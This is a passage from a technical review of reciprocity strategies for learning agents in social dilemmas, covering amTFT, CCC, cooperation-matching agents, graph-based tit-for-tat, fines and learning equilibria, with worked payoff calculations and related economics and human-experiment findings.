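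A CCC agent cannot detect a defection that has not reduced its reward. After a defector scores ten points against it, the chance that the agent has lost nothing is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. A defector scores about twelve times per game against a cooperator, so in 28 per cent of games the agent would never react.

A rough calculation comes close to the measured scores. If the agent cooperates until its first loss and defects from then on, it concedes an average of 7.2 points before it reacts or the game ends, and its expected loss is 14.4. Both sides defect for the remaining 40 per cent of the game, and each loses another 2.3. The agent's total loss of 16.7 is about 11 more than a defector would have lost in its place (12.2 measured), and the defector comes out about 5 points ahead (5.7 measured).

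The amTFT agent avoids this problem because the debit records the partner's gain. A player who scores always gets 1 point, whether the opponent loses 20 points or none.

Luck can evidently also move a measured score by about 5 points. An agent that always cooperates never reacts to its rewards, so its true scores must be the same in both versions of Pong, but its measured Safety fell from −18.4 to −23.6. The changes in amTFT's scores were smaller than that. CCC's Safety fell by 7.6 and its IncentC by 9. The rough calculation predicts drops of about that size, so the reversal is probably real.

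Even so, two amTFT agents cooperated poorly in risky Pong, keeping only about 40 per cent of the gain from cooperation, compared with 73 per cent in ordinary Pong. Some of the drop may be luck, but Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the rollouts need larger batches in risky Pong. When the agent scores in a simulated game, the partner loses either 20 points or nothing, which makes the debit estimates noisier and false alarms more likely. A designer who knows the payoff rule could remove this noise by using the average loss of 2 points in the simulations.

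### False alarms and missed defections

A designer can trade false alarms against missed defections by adjusting the debit threshold for amTFT, or q and α for CCC. But this tuning doesn't help in Risky Pong when an agent has conceded ten points without a loss, because its total is 0, the same as with a cooperative partner. A threshold below 0 misses the defector, and one above 0 punishes every cooperator. Only a longer game helps. The defector has to score 22 times before the chance of no loss falls below 10 per cent, and 44 times before it falls below 1 per cent. At twelve points per 1,000 steps, that takes about 1,800 and 3,700 steps respectively. With p = 0.01, even the 10 per cent level would take about 19,000 steps.

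The two methods have different requirements and tend to fail for different reasons.

| | amTFT | CCC |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence during play | The partner's actions | The agent's own rewards |
| Knowledge of the game | A simulator or an accurate Q function, including the partner's rewards | Usual rewards under cooperation and under exploitation |
| Computation during play | Many rollouts at every step | Little, as the designer can prepare the thresholds in advance |
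| Main assumption | Accurate estimates of what each action is worth | Ergodic rewards, and a game long enough for luck to average out |
| Usual cause of a false alarm | Estimation error | Bad luck |
| Usual cause of a missed defection | A gain that the estimate leaves out | Harm that has not yet reached the agent |

The two kinds of evidence fail for different reasons, so each could serve as a check on the other. For example, an amTFT agent whose rollouts are too short to include its partner's gain may never record a debit, but its own falling rewards would reveal the exploitation. Peysakhovich and Lerer concluded that agents would need to combine both kinds of evidence, but did not build one that does.

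### Punishing the innocent

Economists studying cartels found that when information stays imperfect, some punishment of innocent partners helps sustain cooperation. Better estimates and longer games may therefore not make mistaken punishment unnecessary.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, consider firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls if someone overproduces but also if demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again. An amTFT punishment has the same form, with accumulated debit in place of the price.

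In equilibrium, no firm ever cheats by overproducing. Each firm can work out that the others had no reason to cheat, so they all know that a low price came from weak demand. They must start the price war anyway, because if they excused low prices, overproduction would carry no risk and each firm would cheat. Once the price war has started, no firm gains by restricting its output alone.

In Green and Porter's example of an industry with weekly prices, each normal week has a 2.5 per cent chance of triggering a ten-week price war. Normal periods therefore last 40 weeks on average, and the firms spend a fifth of their time punishing one another even though none of them has done anything wrong. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

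The cost of punishing innocent players depends on how well the signal separates honest play from cheating. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) describe a partnership in which two people each choose to work or shirk. Both get 2 if both work and 0 if both shirk. If only one shirks, the shirker gets 3 and the other gets −1. They see only whether the joint result was good or bad. Let a bad result have probability f when both work and h when one shirks, and let Δ be the future payoff that each partner loses after a bad result. Shirking brings 1 point immediately and raises the chance of losing Δ by h − f, so deterrence requires

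(h − f)Δ ≥ 1.

Two honest partners also lose Δ with probability f in every round, so punishment lowers each one's payoff by at least f/(h − f) per round. With f = 0.1 and h = 0.4, this minimum loss is a third of a point, so each earns at most 1.67 instead of 2. It rises to a full point if h is 0.2, and if h is 0.15 it is 2 points, which is everything they gain from working together. More patience does not reduce the loss, because it makes a given punishment deter cheating more but also makes honest partners lose more from it.

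According to Green and Porter, firms can do better by restricting output a little less than a monopolist would. They give up some profit in normal periods, but cheating becomes less tempting and price wars can be rarer or shorter. A designer of trained agents might similarly prefer a cooperative policy with slightly less than the highest total reward if agents would gain less by defecting from it.

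### What a shared signal can reveal

Both partners in this example suffer after a bad result because it doesn't show who shirked. If it did, punishment could transfer value from the shirker to the other partner instead of destroying it.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) generalized this idea in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*. They showed that the folk theorem can hold when players see only a shared noisy signal of one another's actions, so sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation. The main condition is that cheating by one player must affect the signal differently from cheating by another. The partnership game violates this condition because a bad result is equally likely whichever partner shirks.

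A point in Pong is an unusually good signal of this kind because both players see it and it shows who scored. An agent that counted its partner's points instead of its own losses would have detected the defector in risky Pong after a point or two, without any rollouts. The comparison between amTFT and CCC therefore makes the choice a designer faces in this game look starker than it is. This method would not work in Fishery, where neither player can see the other's catch.

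The problem is harder when each player sees a different signal. In *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Kandori (2001) attributes the difficulty of analysing such games to the lack of common information. Firms that watch the same price begin and end a price war together. A CCC agent that has caught too few fish starts to defect alone. Its partner sees only that fewer mature fish are arriving, and cannot tell whether the cause is bad luck, an attack or a punishment.

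The same difficulty arises in larger groups, where players use reputation to decide whether to cooperate with strangers. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) trains agents by sending the learning signal through differentiable models of the other players, so that an agent can learn how its actions now affect how others treat it later. The paper cites recent theoretical work on private and noisy assessments of reputation but addresses a different question.

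### How people deal with noise

People can cooperate even when each sees only a private signal of the other's moves. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2019), people playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma sustained cooperation whether they saw each other's moves exactly, saw a shared noisy signal or each saw a private one, though they used different strategies in the three cases.

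Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied those strategies in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), using a game in which each intended move had a one in eight chance of turning into its opposite. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. The game continued after each round with probability 7/8. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner received between 1.5 and 4 times as much. People cooperated in 49 to 61 per cent of rounds where cooperation was an equilibrium and in 32 per cent where it was not.

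Players were slow to punish. After a partner's first defection, they cooperated in the next round 63 to 77 per cent of the time in the games with a cooperative equilibrium, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without accidents. Few played tit-for-tat or Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before punishing. Waiting for two defections in a row makes sense at this error rate, because a cooperative partner defects by accident in one round out of eight, but in both of two given rounds only once in 64. However, a partner can then defect every other round without being punished.

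Fudenberg and colleagues also varied the error rate in the game where cooperation was most valuable. People cooperated 78 per cent of the time without errors, 82 per cent with an error rate of one in sixteen and 59 per cent with one in eight, so moderate noise did little harm. FORRT's atlas of replications lists a successful replication by Camerer and colleagues in 2016 on its *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* page.

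### Intentions and accidents

The players in that experiment had to guess what their partners had intended. Peysakhovich and Lerer use a dice game to show how their two agents would differ if both the choice and its result were visible. The original version appeared in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009). One player divides $10 by choosing and rolling one of three dice. The selfish die gives the roller all the money on four of its six faces, an even split on one and nothing on the last. The second die usually produces an even split, and the third usually gives everything to the other player.

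The selfish die is worth $7.50 to the roller on average, and the fair die is worth $5 if it has four even splits and one of each extreme. An amTFT agent that treated the fair die as the cooperative choice would record a debit of $2.50 whenever the roller picked the selfish die, whatever number came up. An agent that judged by the result of a single roll would wrongly blame a fair roller one time in six and fail to catch a selfish roller one time in three.

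Most people cared about the result. After the roll, the second player could add up to $9 to the roller's payoff or subtract up to $9, at no cost. Of 30 people in this role, 11 responded only to the result, 14 to both the result and the choice of die, and none to the choice alone. The other five gave every roller $9. On average, a selfish result lowered the response by $4.29 compared with an even split, while choosing the selfish die lowered it by only $1.47 compared with the fair one.

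Part of the reaction was to the unequal split itself. When the roller had to use a die with equal chances of all three results, a selfish result still lowered the response by $2.17. The rest of the reaction suggests that people hold others responsible for bad luck if those others had some control over the outcome.

Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude from this experiment that people rely on consequences more than is optimal. But the players met only once, so the second player had no future cooperation to protect. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, let players in the repeated game with accidents see each other's intended moves, and found nearly the opposite. When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, people's next move matched the intention 82 per cent of the time.

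Seeing intentions also made cooperation more common.

| Benefit of cooperation relative to its cost | Accidents, intentions hidden | Accidents, intentions visible | No accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

When players could see each other's intentions, they cooperated about as much as they did without any accidents. Rand and colleagues estimate that 77 per cent of players in the low-benefit game, where cooperation brought little benefit, and 69 per cent in the high-benefit game used strategies that ignored accidental results. Most of the rest took results into account. About 15 per cent of players in the low-benefit game also counted accidental defections against their partner, while about 19 per cent in the high-benefit game overlooked an intended defection that had turned into cooperation by accident.

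## Matching a partner's degree of cooperation, with two players or more

An agent that switches between π^C and π^D can only cooperate fully or defect fully, but partners in many games cooperate to varying degrees. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) built an agent that estimates its partner's degree of cooperation on a scale from 0 to 1, then plays a slightly more cooperative policy.

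### Policies between cooperation and defection

Wang and colleagues train each player i on a weighted reward, r_i + a·r_j, where r_j is the partner's reward and a lies between 0 and 1. With a = 0 this is the selfish schedule, and with a = 1 it is the summed one. Values in between should produce partly cooperative players, but training a network for every degree would take too long. They therefore train only two policies and mix them. In each state, a player with degree of cooperation w chooses an action with probability

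π^w = w·π^C + (1 − w)·π^D.

If the defecting policy attacks the partner with probability 0.5 in some state and the cooperative policy never does, a player with w = 0.7 attacks with probability 0.15.

The agent estimates its partner's degree of cooperation from screen images, without access to the partner's actions or rewards. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence of images and outputs the probability that the partner is playing π^C. Wang and colleagues trained it only on partners that played pure π^C, labeled 1, or pure π^D, labeled 0. When they tested it on mixed policies, its output rose almost linearly with the true degree of cooperation. The output also depends on the agent's own policy, so they fitted a separate linear correction for each of the agent's policies.

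Unlike amTFT, this network needs no simulator during play, and unlike CCC, it does not have to wait until the agent is harmed. But it can only recognise defection that resembles its training data. All the partners in the tests came from the same two trained policies, so the results don't show how it would rate a partner that exploits the agent in some other way.

### A reply slightly above the estimate

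A single estimate may be wrong, so the agent smooths it. If d_t is the network's latest output, the running estimate is

e_t = (1 − α)e_{t−1} + αd_t,

and the agent plays with degree e_t + b, up to a maximum of 1. The bonus b lets cooperation grow. Wang and colleagues write the running estimate and the agent's own degree with the same symbol, but an implementation has to store them separately. If the bonus entered the running estimate, then with α = 0.02 and b = 0.1 the agent would cooperate fully with a pure defector within a dozen steps.

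Two agents with b = 0.1, accurate estimates and no smoothing (α = 1) that both start at 0 cooperate fully after ten updates. Each sees 0 and plays 0.1, then sees 0.1 and plays 0.2, and so on. If a partner always defects, the estimate stays at 0, so the agent never plays more than 0.1 against it. Smoothing slows the increase. With α = 0.02, the degree of cooperation rises by only 0.002 per update after the first, and the two agents need about 450 updates to cooperate fully.

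*Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents* (Damer and Gini, 2012) had already used this rule for agents that play a series of different games with each other. Damer and Gini also chose a bonus of 0.1, because it limits the possible loss but is enough to reach full cooperation. Each agent weights the other player's payoff by a number between 0 and 1. The weight is limited to this range because an agent with a weight below 0 would give up some of its own payoff to take revenge, and two agents with weights above 1 would waste payoff by each trying to give the other the larger share.

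In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that perfectly matches its partner's degree of cooperation, with b = 0.1, has a SelfMatch of 3, a Safety of −0.1 and an IncentC of 1.6. An amTFT agent that punishes for two steps has a Safety of −0.33 and an IncentC of 0.67. The comparison overstates the matching agent's advantage because it assumes that the agent knows its partner's probability of cooperating. In practice, the agent would need many rounds to estimate that probability.

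The bonus also keeps the agents from copying a mistake back and forth. Suppose both agents cooperate fully and A once underestimates B's degree as 0.7. A plays 0.8, B answers with 0.9, and A returns to full cooperation. If both agents always underestimate each other, however, the bonus has to be larger than the error. With estimates that are 0.15 too low and a bonus of 0.1, each reply is 0.05 below the last and cooperation gradually breaks down.

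A partner can exploit the bonus too. If the partner cooperates with probability 0.9, the agent still cooperates fully, so the partner earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2 per round instead of 3, and the agent earns 2.7. This is the partner's best fixed probability against b = 0.1. As with CCC, the agent's tolerance determines how often a partner can defect without consequences.

### Apple-Pear and Fruit Gathering

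Wang and colleagues tested the agent in two games. In Apple-Pear, a blue player prefers apples and a red player prefers pears. Each gets 1 point for its preferred fruit and 0.5 for the other, and loses 0.01 points per move. A player cooperates by leaving the other's preferred fruit alone. For this game, they trained a single network to control both players and maximise a weighted sum of their rewards. Equal weights produced the cooperative policies, while weights of 0.75 on a player's own reward and 0.25 on the other's produced that player's defecting policy. More extreme weights risked producing useless policies, since a player whose reward has a weight of zero avoids all fruit.

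In Fruit Gathering, which other researchers introduced in 2017, both players collect apples worth 1 point each, and a collected apple grows back after 40 frames. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for 20 frames. Players defect mainly by firing the beam often.

Cooperation affects the total reward much less in Fruit Gathering than in Apple-Pear. A workshop version of the study, *Achieving Cooperation Through Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), gives the range of average rewards across all pairs of degrees of cooperation.

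| Game | Lowest and highest total | Lowest and highest reward for player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple-Pear | 1.49 and 1.74 | 0.67 and 0.92 |
| Fruit Gathering | 151.1 and 157.0 | 35.5 and 118.1 |

The total rises by 17 per cent in Apple-Pear but by only 4 per cent in Fruit Gathering, probably because the remaining player collects most of the apples that its absent rival would have taken. If the total is lowest under mutual defection and highest under mutual cooperation, each player in Fruit Gathering earns about 75.5 in the first case and 78.5 in the second, while a player who exploits a cooperator earns about 118. If each game counts as one round, even Grim Trigger could sustain cooperation only with a discount factor of at least (118 − 78.5)/(118 − 75.5) ≈ 0.93. Fruit Gathering is therefore a good test of whether an agent can protect itself, but the agent gains little extra reward from cooperation.

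Two copies of the agent reached full cooperation from all four starting combinations, including the hardest, in which both began by defecting. In Apple-Pear this took a few episodes, because a player near its preferred fruit collects it under either policy and so looks cooperative, which encourages its partner to cooperate. In Fruit Gathering the agents took longer, because both had to stop firing before either could look cooperative.

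Wang and colleagues then paired the agent with partners that switched between full cooperation and full defection, for example every 110 episodes in Apple-Pear and every 300 steps in Fruit Gathering. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the pair's total was higher than if the agent had always defected.

These comparisons leave out the reward the agent would have earned by always defecting, which must be higher. The partner changed its behavior on a fixed schedule whatever the agent did, so defecting would not have reduced the partner's future cooperation. The test therefore measures how well the agent follows its partner, but not whether matching gives a self-interested partner a reason to cooperate.

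The network's estimates were worse when the partner switched quickly. In Fruit Gathering, the agent used α = 0.02 for smoothing and judged its partner by the last 50 steps. With smoothing alone, the agent takes 34 steps to make half of any adjustment, and 13 per cent of the adjustment still remains after 100 steps. The 50-step window adds more delay, so an agent whose partner switches every 100 steps has hardly caught up before the next switch. Damer and Gini found a similar limit in a different setting, where their agent could not learn the partner's attitude at all if that attitude had more than a 5 per cent chance of being replaced before each game.

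### Does a mixture always lie in between?

The design assumes that a mixture of π^C and π^D is less cooperative than π^C and more cooperative than π^D. This is always true in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because expected payoffs change in proportion to the probability of cooperating. It can be false in a game with several steps, because the player draws from the mixture again at every step and may combine part of one plan with part of the other.

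*Actor-Critic based Improper Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple example in which a mixture of two policies earns more than either policy alone. A player earns a reward only by taking the right action in each of two consecutive states. One policy does so with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, and the other with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, so each earns 3/16 of the reward on average. Mixing them evenly in each state gives a probability of 1/2 in both, which earns 1/4 of the reward on average. More generally, *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that a policy's value is not a linear function of its action probabilities, so a mixture's value can follow a curve as the mixing weights change.

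A mixture of two policies can also do worse than either policy alone. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's example, a player cooperates by going to the left side of a room and defects by going to the right. Suppose the player starts in the middle, five steps from each side. Under either pure policy, it reaches a side in five steps. If it instead chooses between the two policies with equal probability at each step, it moves at random and takes 25 steps on average to reach a side, neither cooperating nor defecting until then.

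Mixing also distorts the scale in this room. A player with w = 0.6 reaches the left side first with probability

1/(1 + (0.4/0.6)^5) ≈ 0.88,

and at w = 0.9 the probability is above 0.9999. On this scale, raising the degree from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the outcome far more than raising it from 0.8 to 0.9.

Wang and colleagues checked their games by pairing eleven degrees of cooperation for each player over 200,000 episodes. As expected, each player generally earned more when its partner was more cooperative. They stress that the degrees only rank policies, so 0.6 is not twice as cooperative as 0.3. Yet the agent's rule averages these degrees and adds 0.1 to them, which makes sense only if equal steps on the scale mean roughly the same thing for both players. A degree of 0.5 may stand for quite different behaviour in two agents from separate training runs.

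A designer could avoid the distortion by drawing π^C or π^D at the start of each episode and following it throughout. Against a fixed partner, average rewards would be exactly proportional to the mixing weights. However, the partner would see only full cooperation or full defection in each episode and would need many episodes to estimate the agent's degree of cooperation.

### Punishing one defector in a group

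With more than two players, the agent also has to decide whom its response should affect. In many group games, the only way to withdraw cooperation hurts everyone. Tang and colleagues use a standard example, the public goods game. Each of five players can contribute 1 point to a common pool, which is tripled and divided equally among them. A contributor therefore gives up 1 point, and every player, including the contributor, gets 0.6 points back. The table shows what happens if one player defects and another punishes it by also withholding its contribution.

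| Situation | Defector | Punisher | Each other cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five contribute | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The defector withholds | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| The punisher withholds too | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The punishment lowers the payoffs of the defector and the three innocent players by 0.6 each. The punisher gains 0.4, so an amTFT agent in the group would record a debit against it and punish it in turn. Morri and colleagues restrict their 2026 method to two players for this reason. With a single opponent, it is clear who defected and whom the punishment will affect.

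An agent can more easily direct its response at one player if the group game consists of separate interactions between pairs, because it can then stop cooperating with that player and continue cooperating with the rest. It also helps if players can see how others treat one another. In Ord and Blair's 2002 multi-player version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every player knows the past moves between all pairs.

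### Favours that run in a circle

Dealing with each partner separately creates a different problem when the player who receives a favour cannot return it. *Towards Circular and Asymmetric Cooperation in a Multi-player Graph-based Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Le Gléau, Marjou and colleagues, 2022) describes such games with a directed graph. An arrow from one player to another means that the first can help the second, and a number on the arrow gives the maximum amount of help. Each player may also have a limit on the total help it gives.

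Suppose player 1 can help only player 2, player 2 only player 3, and player 3 only player 1. Each pair plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which a player that cannot help counts as defecting. If everyone helps, each player gets 5 from the pair in which it receives help and 0 from the pair in which it gives help, for a total of 5. If nobody helps, each player gets 1 from each of its two pairs, for a total of 2. A player that accepts help but gives none gets 6, so the ring is a social dilemma.

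Ordinary tit-for-tat fails when help passes around a circle of three players. Player 1 helps player 2, gets nothing back from player 2, and stops. To keep cooperating, player 1 would have to recognise that player 2's help returns through player 3.

Le Gléau and colleagues' graph-based tit-for-tat finds such routes with a maximum-flow calculation, which works out how much can pass through a network when each link has a limited capacity. In every round, an agent goes through four steps:

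1. For each other player, it adjusts the most it is willing to give that player according to how much help the player gave to anyone in the last round.
2. It adjusts its total budget for helping according to how much help it received from anyone.
3. It turns the graph into a flow network. A source feeds the agent with its budget, and every arrow that led back to the agent now leads to a sink.
4. It computes the largest flow from the source to the sink and gives each player the amount that the flow sends along the arrow to that player.

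Any flow that reaches the sink represents a chain of favours that starts with the agent and returns to it. In the ring of three, player 1's network runs from the source through players 1, 2 and 3 to the sink. With a budget of 1 and a capacity of 1 on each arrow, the largest flow is 1, so player 1 helps player 2 fully even though player 2 cannot repay it directly.

Suppose player 3 gives only 0.4, and the others adjust by simple copying. Player 1 received 0.4, so it cuts its budget to 0.4. Player 2 sees how little player 3 gave and offers it no more than 0.4. Player 2 can therefore punish the defector before the shortage travels round the ring. But player 1's cut also hurts player 2, which had done nothing wrong.

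The innocent players can avoid this harm if the graph has another route for cooperation. For example, if all three players can help each other without a limit on total effort, each earns 6 when everyone cooperates. If player 3 stops helping, players 1 and 2 can stop helping player 3 and keep helping each other. They then earn 4 each and player 3 earns 2. If they had stopped helping everyone instead, all three would have earned 2, so players 1 and 2 would have lost 2 points each without leaving player 3 any worse off.

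### Generosity that adapts

Simple copying could not start cooperation among players who begin by giving nothing, as Le Gléau and colleagues' players do. Their rule therefore includes a bonus, r. If a is what the player gives and b is what it has observed in return, both on a scale from 0 to 1, then

a_t = αa_{t−1} + (1 − α)[r_{t−1} + (1 − r_{t−1})b_{t−1}],

r_t = max{0, r_{t−1} + β(b_{t−1} − a_{t−1})}.

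Here α slows the player's reactions, and β lowers the bonus whenever the player gives more than it gets. An optional random term occasionally raises r again, in case every player's bonus has fallen to zero.

In a ring where everyone follows the rule, each player gives as much as it receives, so the bonus stays at its starting value r₀. Le Gléau and colleagues show that the amount given after t rounds, starting from zero, is

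1 − [α + (1 − α)(1 − r₀)]^t.

With α = 0.6 and r₀ = 0.7, two of the values used in the main experiment, the players' cooperation after t updates is 1 − 0.72^t as a fraction of full cooperation. They reach 28 per cent after one update, 81 per cent after five and 96 per cent after ten.

An adaptive bonus greatly reduces how much a player gives to a partner who never gives anything. With β = 0.6, a value also taken from the experiment, the player's giving rises to 0.48 in the third round and then falls towards zero. Over the whole game, the player gives a total equal to about 2.2 rounds of full cooperation. With β = 0, the bonus never shrinks, and the player keeps giving 0.7 per round indefinitely. In simulations, Le Gléau and colleagues also found that agents with an adaptive bonus were safer and gave their partners a stronger incentive to cooperate.

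### Three, four and six players

The main experiment placed three, four or six players in a circle, where each could help the next two players. It compared ordinary tit-for-tat with two versions of the graph-based algorithm. One used the standard Ford–Fulkerson method to find a maximum flow, and the other chose a maximum flow that passed through as many players as possible.

Ordinary tit-for-tat failed completely with six players because no two of them could help each other directly. Two players can do so only if the distance between them is 1 or 2 in each direction, and the two distances always add up to the number of players. With four players, those sitting opposite can help each other, and tit-for-tat led to this less profitable arrangement. With three players, every pair can do so, and tit-for-tat came close to the best outcome.

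The version that prioritised long chains did best overall because it drew more players into cooperation. Both graph-based versions had trouble with three players, and Le Gléau and colleagues report the same problem with five. In these games, several circles are equally good, and the algorithm gives the players no way to agree on one. Three players, for example, can pass favours clockwise or anticlockwise, and if they choose different directions, the help does not come back as each expects.

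It also requires every player to know the whole graph and see exactly how much each player helped each other player in the last round. These games represent cooperation as a labelled number, so no learning is involved. In a game played from images, an agent would first have to work out who had helped whom, perhaps with a network like the one Wang and colleagues trained for a single partner.

### Fines and the choice of partners

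Later work on groups has mostly looked for responses that affect only the defector. Tang and colleagues use fines, which let an agent punish one player and keep contributing. In their five-player public goods game, a player gains 0.4 by withholding a contribution, so fines of just over 0.1 from each of the four others should deter it. In simulations, agents reached full cooperation with fines of at least 0.3, even when each fine cost the punisher 1.4. With fines of 0.2, they did so only if the cost was at most 0.4.

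The fines also depend on the degree of defection. Each agent trains a network to predict which actions by another player would most reduce the agent's own reward, and treats the actions with above-average probability as defections. In a version of the public goods game with partial contributions, a player that gave nothing received the full fine, one that gave 0.1 received 79 per cent of it, one that gave 0.2 received 70 per cent, and one that contributed fully received no fine.

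Agents needed accurate detection in a larger game with twelve players, some of whom could pick forbidden berries, which permanently reduced the value of the berries left for the rest. The group earned 439 points with the trained network and 61 when Tang and colleagues replaced it with an untrained one. However, the method works only in games where agents can fine each other, and an agent can fine only the players it can see. Other methods keep the game's actions the same and change what agents are rewarded for. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) does this in games with five players.

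Agents can also avoid defectors. Morri and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which agents saw how others had recently behaved and chose whom to play with. The agents learned to seek out cooperators and to avoid defectors or retaliate against them, which amounts to tit-for-tat across a population. Refusing to play with a defector does not harm other cooperators, but it is possible only when an agent can find a different partner.

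## Reciprocating while both sides are still learning

The amTFT and CCC agents and Wang and colleagues' matching agent all finish training before they meet a partner. They already have a cooperative policy, so they can treat departures from it as evidence of defection. Two agents that start learning in the same game have no such policy to compare against. Each acts at random at first, so a partner that takes the agent's coin may be exploiting it or may not yet have learned what the colours mean. If the agent punishes every harmful action, it will punish partners that are still learning, but if it excuses every one as inexperience, a defector can exploit it unpunished.

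Two selfish learners usually end up defecting against each other. Wolfe and Plotkin note that the known remedies for a pair change the learner itself, for example by giving weight to the group's payoff or anticipating the partner's learning.

No remedy can work with every partner. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give an example. Alice has two actions and Bob has three. Alice gets 2 if Bob matches her action, 0 if he plays her other action, and 1 if he plays his third, safe action. One kind of Bob plays action 1 until Alice plays action 2, and then plays safe forever. Another kind does the same with actions 1 and 2 swapped. Alice cannot tell which Bob she faces, so her first move is a guess, and if she guesses wrong, she gets 1 instead of 2 in every later round. The best average she can guarantee is 1.5, although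 she could have averaged 2 against either Bob by guessing correctly.

Limited punishments remove this trap, but Loftin and Oliehoek prove that the problem remains even when no mistake has permanent consequences. Bob can keep increasing how long Alice must repeat an action before he settles into his response, so she never finds out what the action is worth. In a game where both must pick the same one of N actions to earn 1 point, for every learning algorithm there is a partner of this kind against which it earns nearly ½((N − 2)/N)² points less per round than the best fixed action would. The formula gives 0.06 points for three actions and 0.32 for ten.

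Ordinary learners cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose Bob responds to the average of Alice's past behaviour. After she has played action 1 for 1,000 rounds, she must play action 2 for more than 1,000 rounds before he changes his response. A CCC agent with a long record is slow to change in much the same way. An agent that learns during play therefore has to assume something about how its partner learns.

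### Learning algorithms in equilibrium

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *Efficient Learning Equilibrium*, treat the choice of a learning algorithm as a move in a game between the agents' designers. Let V_i(σ₁, σ₂) be player i's long-run average reward when the players use learning algorithms σ₁ and σ₂. The two algorithms form a learning equilibrium for a class of games if, in every game of that class,

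V₁(σ₁′, σ₂) ≤ V₁(σ₁, σ₂) and V₂(σ₁, σ₂′) ≤ V₂(σ₁, σ₂)

for all alternative algorithms σ₁′ and σ₂′. Neither designer can then gain by deploying a different algorithm, whichever game the agents turn out to be playing.

This requirement is stronger than learning to play a Nash equilibrium. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Both get 2 if both swerve, and both get 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Two learners that each look for the best reply to the other earn at most 4 per round together, so at least one of them earns 2 or less. That learner's designer could replace it with a program that always drives straight. The other learner would then learn to swerve, and the program would earn 3 per round.

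In an efficient learning equilibrium, the players must also come close to their target payoffs, and any deviation must stop being profitable, within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the required accuracy.

Brafman and Tennenholtz construct an efficient learning equilibrium for repeated games in which both players see all actions and payoffs. If each player has k actions, player 1 plays each action k times in a row while player 2 cycles through all of theirs. After k² rounds (four in the Prisoner's Dilemma), both know the whole payoff table. Both players know this schedule and treat any other move as a deviation, so they cannot confuse exploration with defection. After exploring, the players play a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is mutual defection, but in 2004 Brafman and Tennenholtz added a version that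 maximises the total payoff, with payments between the players where one would otherwise lose out.

If one player deviates before the payoffs are known, the other has to punish without knowing which actions will hurt the deviator. The punisher assumes that every combination of actions it has not yet seen gives the deviator nothing, plays the harshest punishment under that assumption, and records the deviator's actual payoff whenever a new combination comes up. The deviator can do better than the punisher expects only by revealing the payoff of a new combination, which can happen at most k² times if each player has k actions.

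The construction can fail if the players cannot see each other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove this with two games that look identical to player 1.

| Player 1's action, player 2's action | Player 1, both games | Player 2, game A | Player 2, game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, first | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| First, second | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Second, first | 5 | −100 | 11 |
| Second, second | 1 | 500 | 10 |

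In game A, the only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to play their second action, and in game B it is for both to play their first. If player 2 behaves in game B exactly as it would in game A, player 1 cannot detect the bluff and also plays as it would in game A. Player 2 then gets 10 instead of 9, and player 1 gets 1 instead of 6. Therefore, no pair of algorithms can be an efficient learning equilibrium for both games. The bluff would fail in a game that player 1 knew to be symmetric, because player 1 could work out player 2's payoffs by swapping the roles in its own.

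### Foolproof Cooperative Learning

Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, extend this approach to symmetric Markov games that the players repeat many times. Their agent, FCL, sees everyone's actions and rewards and starts with no knowledge of the game. With N players, it learns 2N + 1 Q functions:

- one for the total reward when everyone cooperates;
- one per player for the most that player could earn by exploiting the cooperators;
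- one per player for the most that player could earn while all the others tried to keep its reward low.

The agents follow the policy with the highest total reward and take turns in its roles. In an alternating version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 10 and the cooperator gets −3, while mutual cooperation gives each player only −1. The players get the highest total by taking turns to defect, which gives each an average of 3.5. In a symmetric game, rotation always gives the players equal averages, and no other arrangement can give the worst-off player more because the total is already as high as possible.

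FCL agents share the seed of a random-number generator so that they can distinguish exploration from defection. With the shared seed, they all explore at the same moments, which become rarer over time, and no action counts as defection at those moments. At any other time, an agent treats a partner as a defector if the partner's action differs from the best action under the cooperative Q function. Comparing actions in this way made Grim Trigger fail in Coins, where cooperators took different routes to the same coin. FCL agents avoid the problem among themselves because they learn the same Q function from the same data, provided that they start with the same values and break ties in the same way. A cooperative agent from outside the group could still be mistaken for a defector.

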